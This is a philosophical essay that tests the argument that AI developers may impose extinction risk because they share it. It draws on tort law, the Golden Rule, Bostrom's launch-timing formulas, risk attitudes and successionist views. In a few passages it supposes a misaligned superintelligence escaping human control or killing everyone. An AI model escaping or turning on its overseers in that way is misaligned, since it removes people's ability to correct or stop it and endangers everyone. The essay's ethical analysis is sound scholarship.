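Suppose a pilot who takes tourists up in a small plane likes to fly under bridges. He knows the stunt could kill everyone on board, but ordinary life bores him, and he would rather die young than stop flying under bridges. He would be just as happy as a passenger while someone else flew the stunt. He values his passengers' lives as much as his own, but he values his own much too little.

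In the New York case *People v Feingold* (2006), a man trying to kill himself sealed his apartment door with tape, turned on the gas, took tranquillisers and fell asleep in front of the oven. Several hours later a spark, apparently from the refrigerator, caused an explosion that heavily damaged neighbouring apartments. He survived, and nobody else was seriously hurt. Prosecutors charged him with first-degree reckless endangerment, which requires "depraved indifference to human life".

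The trial judge thought the man reckless but not depraved, and convicted him only because an older precedent did not treat depraved indifference as a state of mind. The state's highest court overruled that precedent (as noted in the New York courts' standard jury instructions) and reduced his conviction to a lesser offence of reckless endangerment. This gives some support to the weak form of the shared-risk argument, because a man overwhelmed by despair seems less callous than one who blows up a building for the insurance money. But he was still reckless toward his neighbours, and if he valued their lives as he then valued his own, he can hardly have valued them properly.

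Some parents who kill their children and then themselves make a different mistake. In a 1969 paper, the psychiatrist Phillip Resnick reviewed 131 cases of parents who had killed a child. He classed about half as "altruistic", meaning that the parent had acted in what he or she took to be the child's interest. Some of these parents were suicidal and could not bear to leave the child behind. Such a parent may love the child more than anyone else, but wrongly assumes that a life that seems hopeless to the parent must be hopeless for the child too.

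On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked him out and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died, including Lubitz. French investigators concluded that he had planned his suicide and had probably been in a psychotic depressive episode. His illness may well reduce his culpability, but his presence on the plane is no evidence that he had adequate regard for the other 149 people. Simons similarly argues that a terrorist who expects to die in his own attack deserves serious punishment.

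Lubitz wanted to die and AI developers do not, which is an important difference. These cases show only that one can't infer adequate regard for others from equal treatment alone, because a person may treat everyone, himself included, very badly.

### What would a prudent person accept?

The defender can repair the argument by saying that equal regard is enough provided that the developer values his own life as a prudent person would. This condition excludes the pilot and Lubitz, but most developers seem to meet it, since they take everyday precautions and hope to see their grandchildren.

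Yet if developers must value other people's lives as they value their own, they don't also need to be at risk themselves. Suppose two developers are about to switch on the same system for the same reasons, and both think there is a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. One is healthy. The other has an incurable disease and will die before the system could do any harm. If a prudent person in ordinary health would refuse the gamble, both developers are wrong to impose it. If such a person would accept it, the healthy developer has no better justification than the dying one. Knowing which of them might be killed doesn't help us work out what prudence allows.

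The healthy developer's own exposure may still be some evidence that he has thought about the risk as one of the people it threatens. But he may have a poor imagination, or he may be in a race that he thinks will go on without him, in which case his choice is little evidence of whether he considers the danger acceptable.

Prudence is also a strange guide to other people's lives, because it depends so heavily on whose life it is. It may be prudent for a man of eighty with heart failure to have an operation that kills one patient in five. It would be appalling to perform the same operation on his healthy granddaughter, however much he loved her. (People in the same position can also differ in how cautious they are, which raises a separate problem.)

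Valuing other people's lives as one values one's own requires more than accepting the same risk they face. A developer might prudently accept a 1% chance of death in return for great wealth and fascinating work. But if he values everyone else's life as highly as his own, he must also count the 80 million expected deaths among them, which his personal rewards come nowhere near justifying. Only enormous benefits to other people could justify the gamble. His willingness to face the same odds as everyone else shows that he would take the risk for himself, but it doesn't show that he gave any weight to their lives.

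### Does the developer satisfy the Golden Rule?

Immanuel Kant called the negative form of the Golden Rule trivial in a footnote to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). This form tells people not to do to others what they would not want done to themselves. He thought many people would happily go without help from others if that excused them from giving any. A criminal could also use the rule to argue against being sent to prison, since the judge would not want to go there either.

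Both complaints arise because what the rule allows depends on what the person applying it wants. The stunt pilot can sincerely say that he is treating his passengers as he would like to be treated. A developer who is thrilled by the prospect of superintelligence, and would gladly let someone else gamble with his life to bring it about, can say the same.

Modern defenders have a good answer to this. In *Ethics and the Golden Rule* (2013), the philosopher Harry Gensler says that we should treat others only as we consent to being treated in the same situation. Without "in the same situation", he points out, the rule would absurdly require a patient who wants a surgeon to take out his appendix to take out the surgeon's. Being in the same situation includes having the other person's needs and wishes. The pilot must therefore imagine himself as a nervous tourist who has paid to look at the harbour,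 and ask whether he is willing to be flown under a bridge in that situation. R. M. Hare had already answered Kant's objection about the criminal in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), by insisting that the judge put himself in the place of everyone his decision affects, including the criminal's future victims.

This version of the rule is much better, but it gives a developer no special credit for being in danger himself. He has to imagine being a nurse in Lagos who has never asked for superintelligence, or a child with seventy years ahead of her. He could do that just as well from a safe bunker, and he might never try even if he would die with everyone else. Imagining other people's lives may also lead him to ask whether they would consent to the gamble, which he cannot settle by being willing to take part himself.

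Gensler treats the golden rule mainly as a test of consistency, so it cannot correct every bad desire. Hare worried about what he called the fanatic, someone so devoted to an ideal that he would sincerely accept his own destruction for it. Such a person can put himself in his victims' place and still be willing to harm them. Hare thought such fanatics were rare but admitted his form of argument could not refute them.

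### Gambling with what is one's own

The equal-regard argument also assumes that if a person may take a risk with his own life, he may take it with someone else's. This conflicts with ordinary morality. The philosopher Michael Slote observed in *Morality and Self-Other Asymmetry* (1984) that we think it permissible, if foolish, to give up a large benefit so that a stranger can have a small one, but not to take a large benefit from a stranger to get a small one for ourselves. Similarly, a man who carelessly injures his neighbour's hand has done wrong, but if he injures his own he has only been stupid.

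Criminal law largely follows this pattern. Stark's thesis gives the example of a person who buys a television knowing that she may then be unable to pay her bills. He says one could call her reckless, but her conduct is unlikely to be a matter for the criminal courts. He also cites the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who argues that imposing a risk takes away some of the victim's safe options. People in front of a carelessly fired rifle can no longer stand there safely. They don't regain that option if the shooter also gives up his own safety by arranging for the bullet to ricochet past his head.

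The United States Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). A Jehovah's Witness had let her nine-year-old niece, who was in her care, offer religious magazines to passers-by on the street in the evening. The woman was on the same street and believed in the work as deeply as her niece did, but the court upheld her conviction under the state's child labour law. Justice Rutledge wrote that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves", but that it did not follow that they could make martyrs of their children.

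Theodore Sider tried to make the asymmetry precise in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice* (1993). He proposed that an act is wrong if and only if some alternative would be better both for everyone in total and for everyone apart from the agent. Suppose I have a migraine, you have a mild headache, and there is one pill. I may give it to you, although it would do me more good, because no alternative would be better for you. If the migraine is yours and I take the pill for my mild headache, I act wrongly, because giving it to you would be better both in total and for you.

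Under a rule of this kind, a developer may accept his own tiny share of the expected loss as freely as he likes, but he must justify the rest as he would if he were safe himself.

Philosophers disagree about why the asymmetry exists. In *From Rights to Prerogatives* (2021), Daniel Muñoz suggests that people have rights against themselves as well as against others, but can waive the rights they hold against themselves whenever they choose. On this view, a man who risks his own life wrongs nobody because he has waived his right against himself, but he cannot waive other people's rights for them.

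Some philosophers reject the asymmetry between risking one's own life and risking someone else's. Kant thought that people have duties to themselves that they cannot waive, and a strict utilitarian counts the agent's life as one life among many. But rejecting the asymmetry doesn't help the shared-risk argument, because if gambling with one's own life is as serious as gambling with a stranger's, a developer who shares the risk has endangered one more person.

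### People who would accept being replaced

The equal-regard argument is most reassuring when the person imposing the risk thinks human extinction would be a disaster. A few prominent people in AI have said it might not be. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay about the moral views of people at AI companies, quotes Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Asked about AI causing human extinction, Sutton said that if humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he thought "it would be OK". He has also called succession to AI inevitable and said people should not resist it.

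Sutton was answering a hypothetical question, and accepting an outcome in conversation is very different from imposing it on anyone. But a developer who held this view and acted on it would treat everyone equally, because he would be among those replaced. He would be neither a hypocrite nor a coward, yet he would be willing to give up every human life, including his own, for something that most of the people who died would have valued far less than he did.

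The essay calls the belief that AIs should replace humans "successionism" and finds it in two groups. The first, accelerationists, want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use. The essay's evidence about them is uneven. Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, wrote that "staying perpetually anchored to the human form" would be too restrictive, but he could have meant that humans should change, not that they should die. The essay also reports that Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, called digital life the "natural and desirable next step", but this account is second-hand.

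The essay's main target is total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the total wellbeing of all conscious beings. If AIs could be conscious, and could turn energy into happiness far more efficiently than humans, the theory seems to imply that they should get nearly everything. Philosophers have long discussed such a "utility monster" as an objection to utilitarianism. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and, according to the essay, propose a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. The essay raises the concern that utilitarians at AI companies would accept a real risk of extinction for a future like that.

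A utilitarian who reasoned this way could claim, with more justification than almost anyone, to value other people's lives as their own, since giving no special weight to oneself is central to utilitarianism. Equal regard is therefore a poor safeguard here. It determines how one human life compares with another, but not how all human lives together compare in value with a galaxy of contented machines.

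It is hard to say how many developers think like this. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, thinks that roughly one in ten people working in AI would not mind humanity dying out, because they expect AIs to be morally better than we are. He thinks another one in twenty would accept it because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. These are his own estimates, and people may keep such opinions quiet. After expressing accelerationist views on X, Michael Druggan announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of his posts about his "stance on AI philosophy".

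AI Frontiers also names people at Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, which the essay calls a utilitarian-aligned movement, and lists who once lived with or married whom. These ties don't show what any of them thinks about human extinction, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse it. Even someone who finds utilitarianism persuasive may not be willing to see humanity replaced, so one would need to know what these people think about it before saying that they are.

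Utilitarians also have a strong substantive reply. Nobody knows whether AIs will be conscious, and an AI that killed everyone might fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who believed that should urge the companies to slow down.

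However, the reply works only if the catastrophe leaves nothing valuable behind. As the essay points out, Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished threats to all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AIs, from threats to humans in particular. If humans died out and blissful AIs spread through the cosmos, the loss would be total if only humans counted, but negligible if AIs counted too. A utilitarian confident that the AIs would be happy would have much less reason to wait.

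The essay instead recommends Eigenism, which weights a person's concern for others by how closely they are connected. It would let parents care more for their own children than for strangers, and its supporters say it does not imply that humanity should be replaced. But it is an odd principle to urge on AI developers, because nearly everyone their work endangers is a stranger. A developer who followed it might try hard to protect his family and still give too little weight to a village he has never heard of.

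## Do developers face the same dangers and stand to gain the same benefits as everyone else?

A developer who cares about strangers as much as his own family may still give them a worse deal than he gets himself. Defenders of the shared-risk argument sometimes suggest that developers may fairly impose the danger because they face it too. That would be more convincing if the public also endangered developers, or if both groups stood to gain and lose the same things.

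### Pilots and homeowners

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that whether someone who injures another person should have to pay for it depends on whether the two had been endangering each other. A risk is reciprocal when people impose it on one another to about the same degree. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other, so neither owner owes the other anything for a collision unless one of them was careless. A plane also endangers the people in the houses below, who do nothing to endanger the plane. If it crashes into a house, its owner should pay even if nobody was careless.

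The pilot would probably die in that crash too, but this doesn't make the risk reciprocal. Fletcher's test depends on the risk the homeowners impose on the pilot, so the risk he imposes on himself doesn't count. The same applies to an AI developer. If his system goes wrong, he may die along with a nurse in Lagos, but nothing she does could kill everyone at Anthropic.

Rival developers do endanger one another. Fletcher allows for smaller communities of risk within larger ones, and suggests that careless drivers may impose reciprocal risks on one another. On that view, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have little cause to complain if the other destroyed it, much as the Florida judges thought that a drag racer had no claim to protection from a race he had joined. People outside the industry would still have a complaint against both companies.

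An activity can create reciprocal risks in one place and not in another. In the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay even though he was legally entitled to build it. The legal scholar George Fletcher thinks the owner would not have had to pay in a textile district full of mills and reservoirs, where each owner threatened the rest with flooding. If every country had its own frontier AI company, countries might impose something like reciprocal risks on each other, but at present a few companies endanger everyone.

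A developer's good intentions would not change this either. Fletcher argues that once a risk is nonreciprocal, the attitude of the person who creates it is irrelevant to whether the victim should recover. (He is discussing compensation, so a kind motive could still reduce blame.)

Developers might welcome one part of his theory. Fletcher thinks everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk, but he doesn't conclude that courts should ban every activity that violates it. He accepts that society may need some people to bear more danger than others, provided that whoever creates the danger compensates those it injures. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so developers relying on his permission to impose unequal risks would be unable to meet its condition. Fletcher was writing about floods and plane crashes, and he does not say what should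 happen when compensation is impossible.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's test and argues that two other considerations matter more: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. The first counts against developers, because they could resign, while the nurse has no way to escape the risk. The second is harder to judge, because the nurse might benefit enormously. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, also thinks that accident law should pay more attention to whether people share the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly.

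### Exchanging one risk for another

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, tries to say what a fair division of risks and benefits would look like. He starts with a right not to have other people endanger one's health or property, then asks when other considerations can override it. It isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because that would allow a factory to poison its neighbours for the profit of people who live elsewhere. But requiring every risk to benefit the person it endangers would be too strict. It would stop all traffic, because a stranger's car journey endangers the pedestrians he passes without benefiting them.

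His solution is to let people exchange risks. I accept some danger from your driving, and in return you accept some from mine. The risks can also come from different activities. You might live beside a factory that makes something only I use, while I live beside one that makes something only you use, and we could both be better off than if neither factory existed.

This still permits some plainly unfair arrangements. Hansson imagines a society with two classes, in which one leads a protected life while the other does all the dangerous work. The system benefits everyone if the workers are slightly better off than they would be outside society. He therefore proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only within a fair system of risk-taking that leaves her better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a system might have to compensate for inequalities caused by disease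 and disability.

One of the rules Hansson considers before reaching a final standard mentions people who face the same risk, but it also requires the benefits to outweigh the risk for each of them, so sharing the danger is not sufficient. To meet Hansson's final standard, a developer would have to show that the nurse is better off with frontier AI development than without it, and that she gets a fair share of what it produces.

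### Is superintelligence more like surgery?

Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest argument that she would be better off, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of the AI companies often make, than like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill her. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might find cures for nearly all of it.

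His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Suppose a person has *A* years left without superintelligence and would have *B* years left if it went well, and let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. After a launch she can expect (1 − *x*) × *B* years, so launching raises her life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − *A* / *B*.

Bostrom sets *A* at 40, roughly the average for people now alive. For *B*, he supposes medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. The highest risk worth taking is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

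Even the lower figure exceeds Amodei's estimate of 10–25%. If Bostrom's assumptions are right, an average person could accept a developer's own account of the danger and still expect to live longer if he went ahead. That is a serious answer to the charge of recklessness, though like the surgeon's defence it doesn't depend on sharing the danger. (In Bostrom's comparison, the patient also makes the decision herself, which the public has not done.)

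A choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom goes on to model waiting. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but more people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If *m* is a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, *n* is her yearly chance after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, his equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

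(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*).

For someone with 40 years left, *m* is 1/40 and *n* is 1/1,400. If researchers can cut the risk by a tenth every year, *r* is about 0.105, and the formula gives 19%. A technology that started with a 50% chance of killing everyone would take about nine years to become that safe. If the risk were already below 19%, waiting would lose more years of life than it saved.

Bostrom acknowledges that this leaves a lot out. He counts only people who are alive now, although he considers future generations important. He treats the launch date as something a person could choose, although nobody controls it, and he lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He tentatively advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully, because researchers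 can learn most about its safety once they have the system to test.

### The same odds for people of different ages

An average can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it went well, but has a 30% chance of killing everyone at once. The table applies Bostrom's simplest model to three people.

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it goes well | Highest risk worth taking | Expected years at a 30% risk | Result |
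|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 67% | 21 | gains 11 years |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 42 | gains 2 years |
| 70 | 90 | 22% | 63 | loses 7 years |

All three would die in the same catastrophe, and each would gain 20 years from success. But the child has 70 years to lose and the old man only ten. If the old man were the developer, he could truthfully say that he had taken the same gamble as the child, and that he had taken it prudently. Yet he would have reduced her life expectancy by seven years to increase his own by eleven.

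The disagreement nearly vanishes if success would let everyone live for 1,400 years. The highest risks worth taking are then 99%, 97% and 95%, so all three would prefer an immediate launch to none at all, even at a 90% risk. They would still disagree about when. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, the waiting formula would tell the old man to launch after about four months, when the risk was 48%, and the child to wait 14 years, until it was 11%. (The formula assumes that a person's chance of dying is the same every year, which isn't true of anybody, so these figures are only illustrative.)

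Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. He adds that older people may also care about their grandchildren, and that younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

Not every inequality between developers and the public favours the developers, which partly helps their case. Altman and Amodei are in their early forties and very rich, so on Bostrom's account they have more to lose from an early launch than a pensioner with cancer has. If they hurried for her sake, they would be accepting a worse gamble than the one they gave her.

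But the argument that poor people should want an early launch depends on them getting the medicine. If the new treatments are expensive, superintelligence might add 20 years to the life of someone in San Francisco and only two to the life of a villager who has 40 years left. The highest risk worth taking for the villager would then be 1 − 40/42, or about 5%, which is half of Amodei's lowest figure. She would face the same chance of extinction as a developer for a tenth of the extra years. Hansson's rule would forbid this even if the risk were 4% and her life expectancy rose slightly, because she would be like the lower class in his divided society.

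### People the calculation leaves out

Häggström, whose drawbridge example showed how little of the danger falls on the person who creates it, was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!* he says he is 58 and hopes to reach 65. Bostrom's model implies that someone his age should be keener on an early launch than most people, but Häggström finds the idea abhorrent, partly because he cares about future generations, which the model leaves out.

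Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what the model assumes. If someone asked them what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, he thinks few would say 95%, 20%, or even 1%, and most would find the question absurd. A defender of Bostrom could say that they are confused about their own interests, but Häggström objects that launching superintelligence on that basis would be a kind of paternalism that might well kill everyone. He offers no survey to support his guess, and a person who had just received a fatal diagnosis might answer differently. Still, he is right that people want other things besides a longer life expectancy.

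Häggström is harsher about Bostrom's disclaimers, which he thinks let Bostrom argue for rushing ahead and then deny having recommended it. This seems a little unfair, since the paper's subtitle limits it to existing people and its conclusion repeats the limits. But Häggström has a point about how others may use the paper, since a developer who wanted to hurry could quote the 97% without the disclaimers.

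If superintelligence goes well, future generations may gain more than anyone alive today, but they gain nothing from developing it sooner. A girl who would be born in 2090 cannot die of cancer in 2035, so a 20-year delay does her no harm and could make it much more likely that she lives at all. Some philosophers would reply that if she is never born, nobody has suffered a loss. That would mean she has no complaint, but not that developers had given her anything in exchange for the risk.

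A reader of Bostrom's paper raised a different objection online. Bostrom says in a footnote that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. Suppose, then, that killing 97% of people would let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so the simplest model favours the killing, although nearly everyone would find it monstrous. The reader added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the survivors of the massacre could at least have descendants.

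Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He also suggested that killing people at random might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. He pointed out that even if a fair lottery chose the victims, some people would die and others would live for centuries, and many people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

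Bostrom's last reply is the best defence of the shared-risk argument in the exchange. A developer who gambles with everyone's life differs from someone who would carry out the massacre, because he is not planning to enjoy a thousand years at the expense of the dead. But the outcome is equal only because nobody survives. A plague that kills everyone is more equal than one that kills half, and nobody would prefer it for that reason. Bostrom's remark about allowing progress to continue also fits a government that declines to ban a technology better than a company that builds it, since the company is making the progress itself.

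### Money, power and a place in history

Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but treats this as outside the scope of his paper. Those gains are central to the question here because they can make a gamble worthwhile for a developer when it isn't for anyone else.

His own formula lets a person give different weights to the quality of life before and after superintelligence. Suppose a nurse and a founder each have 40 years left, and would each have 60 if superintelligence went well. The nurse expects her life to be about as good as it is now, so the highest risk worth taking for her is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The founder expects to be one of the most admired people in history and thinks each year would be one and a half times as good, so his limit is 1 − 40/(1.5 × 60), or 56%. At a risk of 40%, the launch would be worth it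 for him but not for her, although they face the same chance of death.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in its stock-market flotation, about twice the $965 billion at which investors had valued it in its last private funding round. CBS News reported more cautiously in October that the company's value was expected to top $1 trillion. At $2 trillion, a 1% stake would be worth $20 billion.

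A founder can enjoy his fortune before a catastrophe, though it would be useless to him once he was dead, as the online commenter said. A founder who sells shares in 2027 has ten years to spend the money even if superintelligence kills him in 2037, and he keeps all of it if no catastrophe happens. In that respect he resembles the fund manager who collects his bonus every good year until the crash, except that the catastrophe would hurt the founder too.

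Money may not be the main attraction for people who already have more than they can spend. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition move Amodei more than profit does, partly because of the essay's closing lines about humanity finding the strength to prevail at the last minute. He reads them as the words of a man who sees himself as a superhero. That is a lot to infer from a final paragraph, since many people who write about great dangers end on such a note. But the founders would keep their fame even after giving away their money, and the companies reward their staff with prestige too. Current and former researchers told the AI safety group Palisade Research that AI companies celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to The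 Standard.

Developers also gain power. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, and together with its employees they can overrule the trust that is supposed to help oversee it. The founders may use this power well, and it could protect them from shareholders who want them to compromise on safety. But a handful of people will still help decide how much danger everyone faces, while ordinary people who share the danger have no such say.

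Anthropic's warning to investors illustrates the difference between sharing a danger and sharing the benefits. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the warning applies to advanced systems developed or operated without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if they are misused or turned into weapons. The prospectus also says that a serious accident at any AI company could provoke a public backlash and new regulation, which might hurt Anthropic's business.

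A prospectus exists to protect people who may lose money, so it describes a disaster for humanity as a threat to the share price. An investor who decides that the risk is too great can keep her money by declining to buy, but she gives up her share of the profits and remains in just as much danger from the catastrophe. Most people will never have that choice, because they have no savings to invest.

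Anthropic's founders would object that this ignores the benefits that don't go to shareholders. In a letter in the prospectus, they say they founded the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers, and the company expects faster cures for diseases and higher productivity throughout the economy. If that happens, billions of people who own no shares will be better off. Inventors often become rich by making something useful, which is not unfair in itself. But a person with a large private reward for success is a poor judge of whether the public's smaller reward is worth the same risk.

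### Disasters that developers might survive

We have assumed so far that the catastrophe would kill everyone, which is the best case for the shared-risk argument. Bostrom says it is far from certain that everyone would die, even if a misaligned superintelligence escaped human control. He mentions this as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of losing control. But if some people would survive, developers and their families might be among them.

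Other disasters could be smaller still. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people could use its models to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, told Palisade that nobody knew whether the race would end in curing cancer, "losing every job or maybe all dead". If every job disappeared, the owners of AI companies would be much better placed than people who live on their wages.

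Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and a 20% chance that it instead helps someone start an epidemic that kills 10% of people. An ordinary person's total risk of death is 2% + (20% × 10%), or 4%. The developer has a house in the country, a year's supply of food and a private doctor, so he puts his own chance of dying in such an epidemic at 1%. His total risk is therefore 2.2%, about half the ordinary person's, even though he shares the danger of extinction equally. Across eight billion people, extinction and the epidemic each account for 160 million expected deaths, and he would probably escape the epidemic.

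A developer could benefit from some disasters. Amodei lists AI companies among those who might use powerful AI to seize control of a country or the world. Whoever succeeded would not share the losses of the people they ruled.

Some prominent people in AI have talked about preparing for disaster. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a large piece of land in Big Sur that he could fly to. The disasters he discussed were a synthetic virus, nuclear war and an attack by AI. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can).

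This evidence is easy to overstate. Many people with no connection to AI keep emergency supplies, and storing antibiotics doesn't mean someone has decided to let his neighbours die. Talking about a bunker in a meeting is also very different from having one. According to Hao, Sutskever wanted a bunker because governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists who built it would need protection. If so, developers might be in more danger than the public in some crises.

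Such preparations would also be of little use against a hostile superintelligence. In 2023 Altman told *The Wall Street Journal* that none of his would help if AGI went wrong. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that Musk had told Hassabis people should colonise Mars partly so that they would have somewhere to go if AI turned against them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

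If Hassabis is right, no developer can buy protection from extinction. But gas masks and a remote house might well help in an epidemic or a war, so a developer who has them cannot claim to face the same danger from those disasters as everyone else.

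## May someone impose a gamble on people who are less willing to take risks?

Suppose none of these inequalities existed. A developer and a nurse are the same age, neither has a house in the country, and each would live 20 years longer if superintelligence went well. They agree about the odds and value every year of life equally. They could still disagree about whether to build it, because one may be more willing to risk a terrible outcome for a good one.

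Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, describes a patient choosing between two treatments. One will certainly shorten her life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all. The second shortens her life by only 1.8 years on average, but choosing the first would not seem to be a mistake. A patient who chooses it has a cautious risk attitude, meaning that she gives more weight to a gamble's worse outcomes relative to its better ones. A bold developer may therefore sincerely accept a gamble for himself that other people have good reason to refuse.

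### The same gamble for cautious and bold people

Economists usually assume that a rational person maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom's simplest model does this with years of life. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, thinks rationality allows other methods too, and defends one called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, since the person is guaranteed at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting that improvement and *r* is called the risk function.

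If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might square the chance, so that an 80% chance of a benefit gets a weight of 64% and a 30% chance gets 9%. A bold person might take the square root, which gives weights of 89% and 55%. Both have the odds right, but the cautious person cares less about benefits that she will get only if things go well.

Buchak applies this to someone deciding whether to leave a dull, stable job for a risky start-up. Staying is worth 4 on her scale. The start-up is worth 4.01 to someone who maximises expected utility, 3.10 to the cautious person and 4.88 to the bold one. People who join start-ups may therefore be bolder, on average, than people who stay.

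Now suppose a person can either have 40 more years of life for certain or take a gamble. The gamble gives her 60 years with probability 1 − *x* and kills her immediately otherwise. The worst outcome is worth nothing, so the gamble's risk-weighted value is

*r*(1 − *x*) × 60.

It is worth taking if this is more than 40, which means that *r*(1 − *x*) must be more than 2/3.

| Risk attitude | When to accept | Highest acceptable *x* | Value of the gamble at a 25% risk |
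|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (squares the chance) | (1 − *x*)² > 2/3, so 1 − *x* > 0.816 | 18% | 34 years |
| Neutral (maximises expected years) | 1 − *x* > 0.667 | 33% | 45 years |
| Bold (takes the square root) | √(1 − *x*) > 2/3, so 1 − *x* > 0.444 | 56% | 52 years |

If Amodei's range of 10–25% is the chance of extinction, all three would accept the gamble at 10%, but the cautious person would refuse it at 25%, because 34 years is less than the 40 she already has.

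At a 40% risk, the gamble is worth about 46 years to a bold developer and 22 to a cautious nurse. He would take it eagerly even if he were the only person in danger. He may value her life as much as his own, and so think he is doing her a favour. His willingness to share the risk shows that the gamble is acceptable to someone with his attitude to risk, but hers is different.

This disagreement matters less if success would bring enormous benefits. If it would let people live for 1,400 years, as Bostrom supposes, even the cautious person in the table should accept a risk of up to 83%. A developer who believes that figure can admit that the public is cautious and still claim that almost everyone would gain. But that claim also holds only if people value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years, and Häggström doubts that ordinary people think about their lives this way.

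*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report that OpenAI helped fund, cites decades of evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk averse in most situations. Some of the best-known evidence comes from choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

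In both cases, going for the larger prize means swapping an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. People tend to refuse the swap when it means giving up a certainty and accept it when it doesn't. No one who maximises expected utility can make both choices, however much they value the money, but Buchak's cautious person can. A healthy young woman who expects to live another 60 years would be gambling with something close to a certainty, so she may well be especially reluctant to do it.

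### How much risk of extinction would people accept?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for economic growth. He imagines a planner who wants the greatest total welfare and must decide how long to use AI. AI would make the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it would carry a 1% chance of killing everyone.

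The answer depends mainly on a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which reflects how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a coefficient of 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to her wellbeing, however rich she is. At 2 or 3, the value of extra consumption falls so fast that her wellbeing cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much she consumes.

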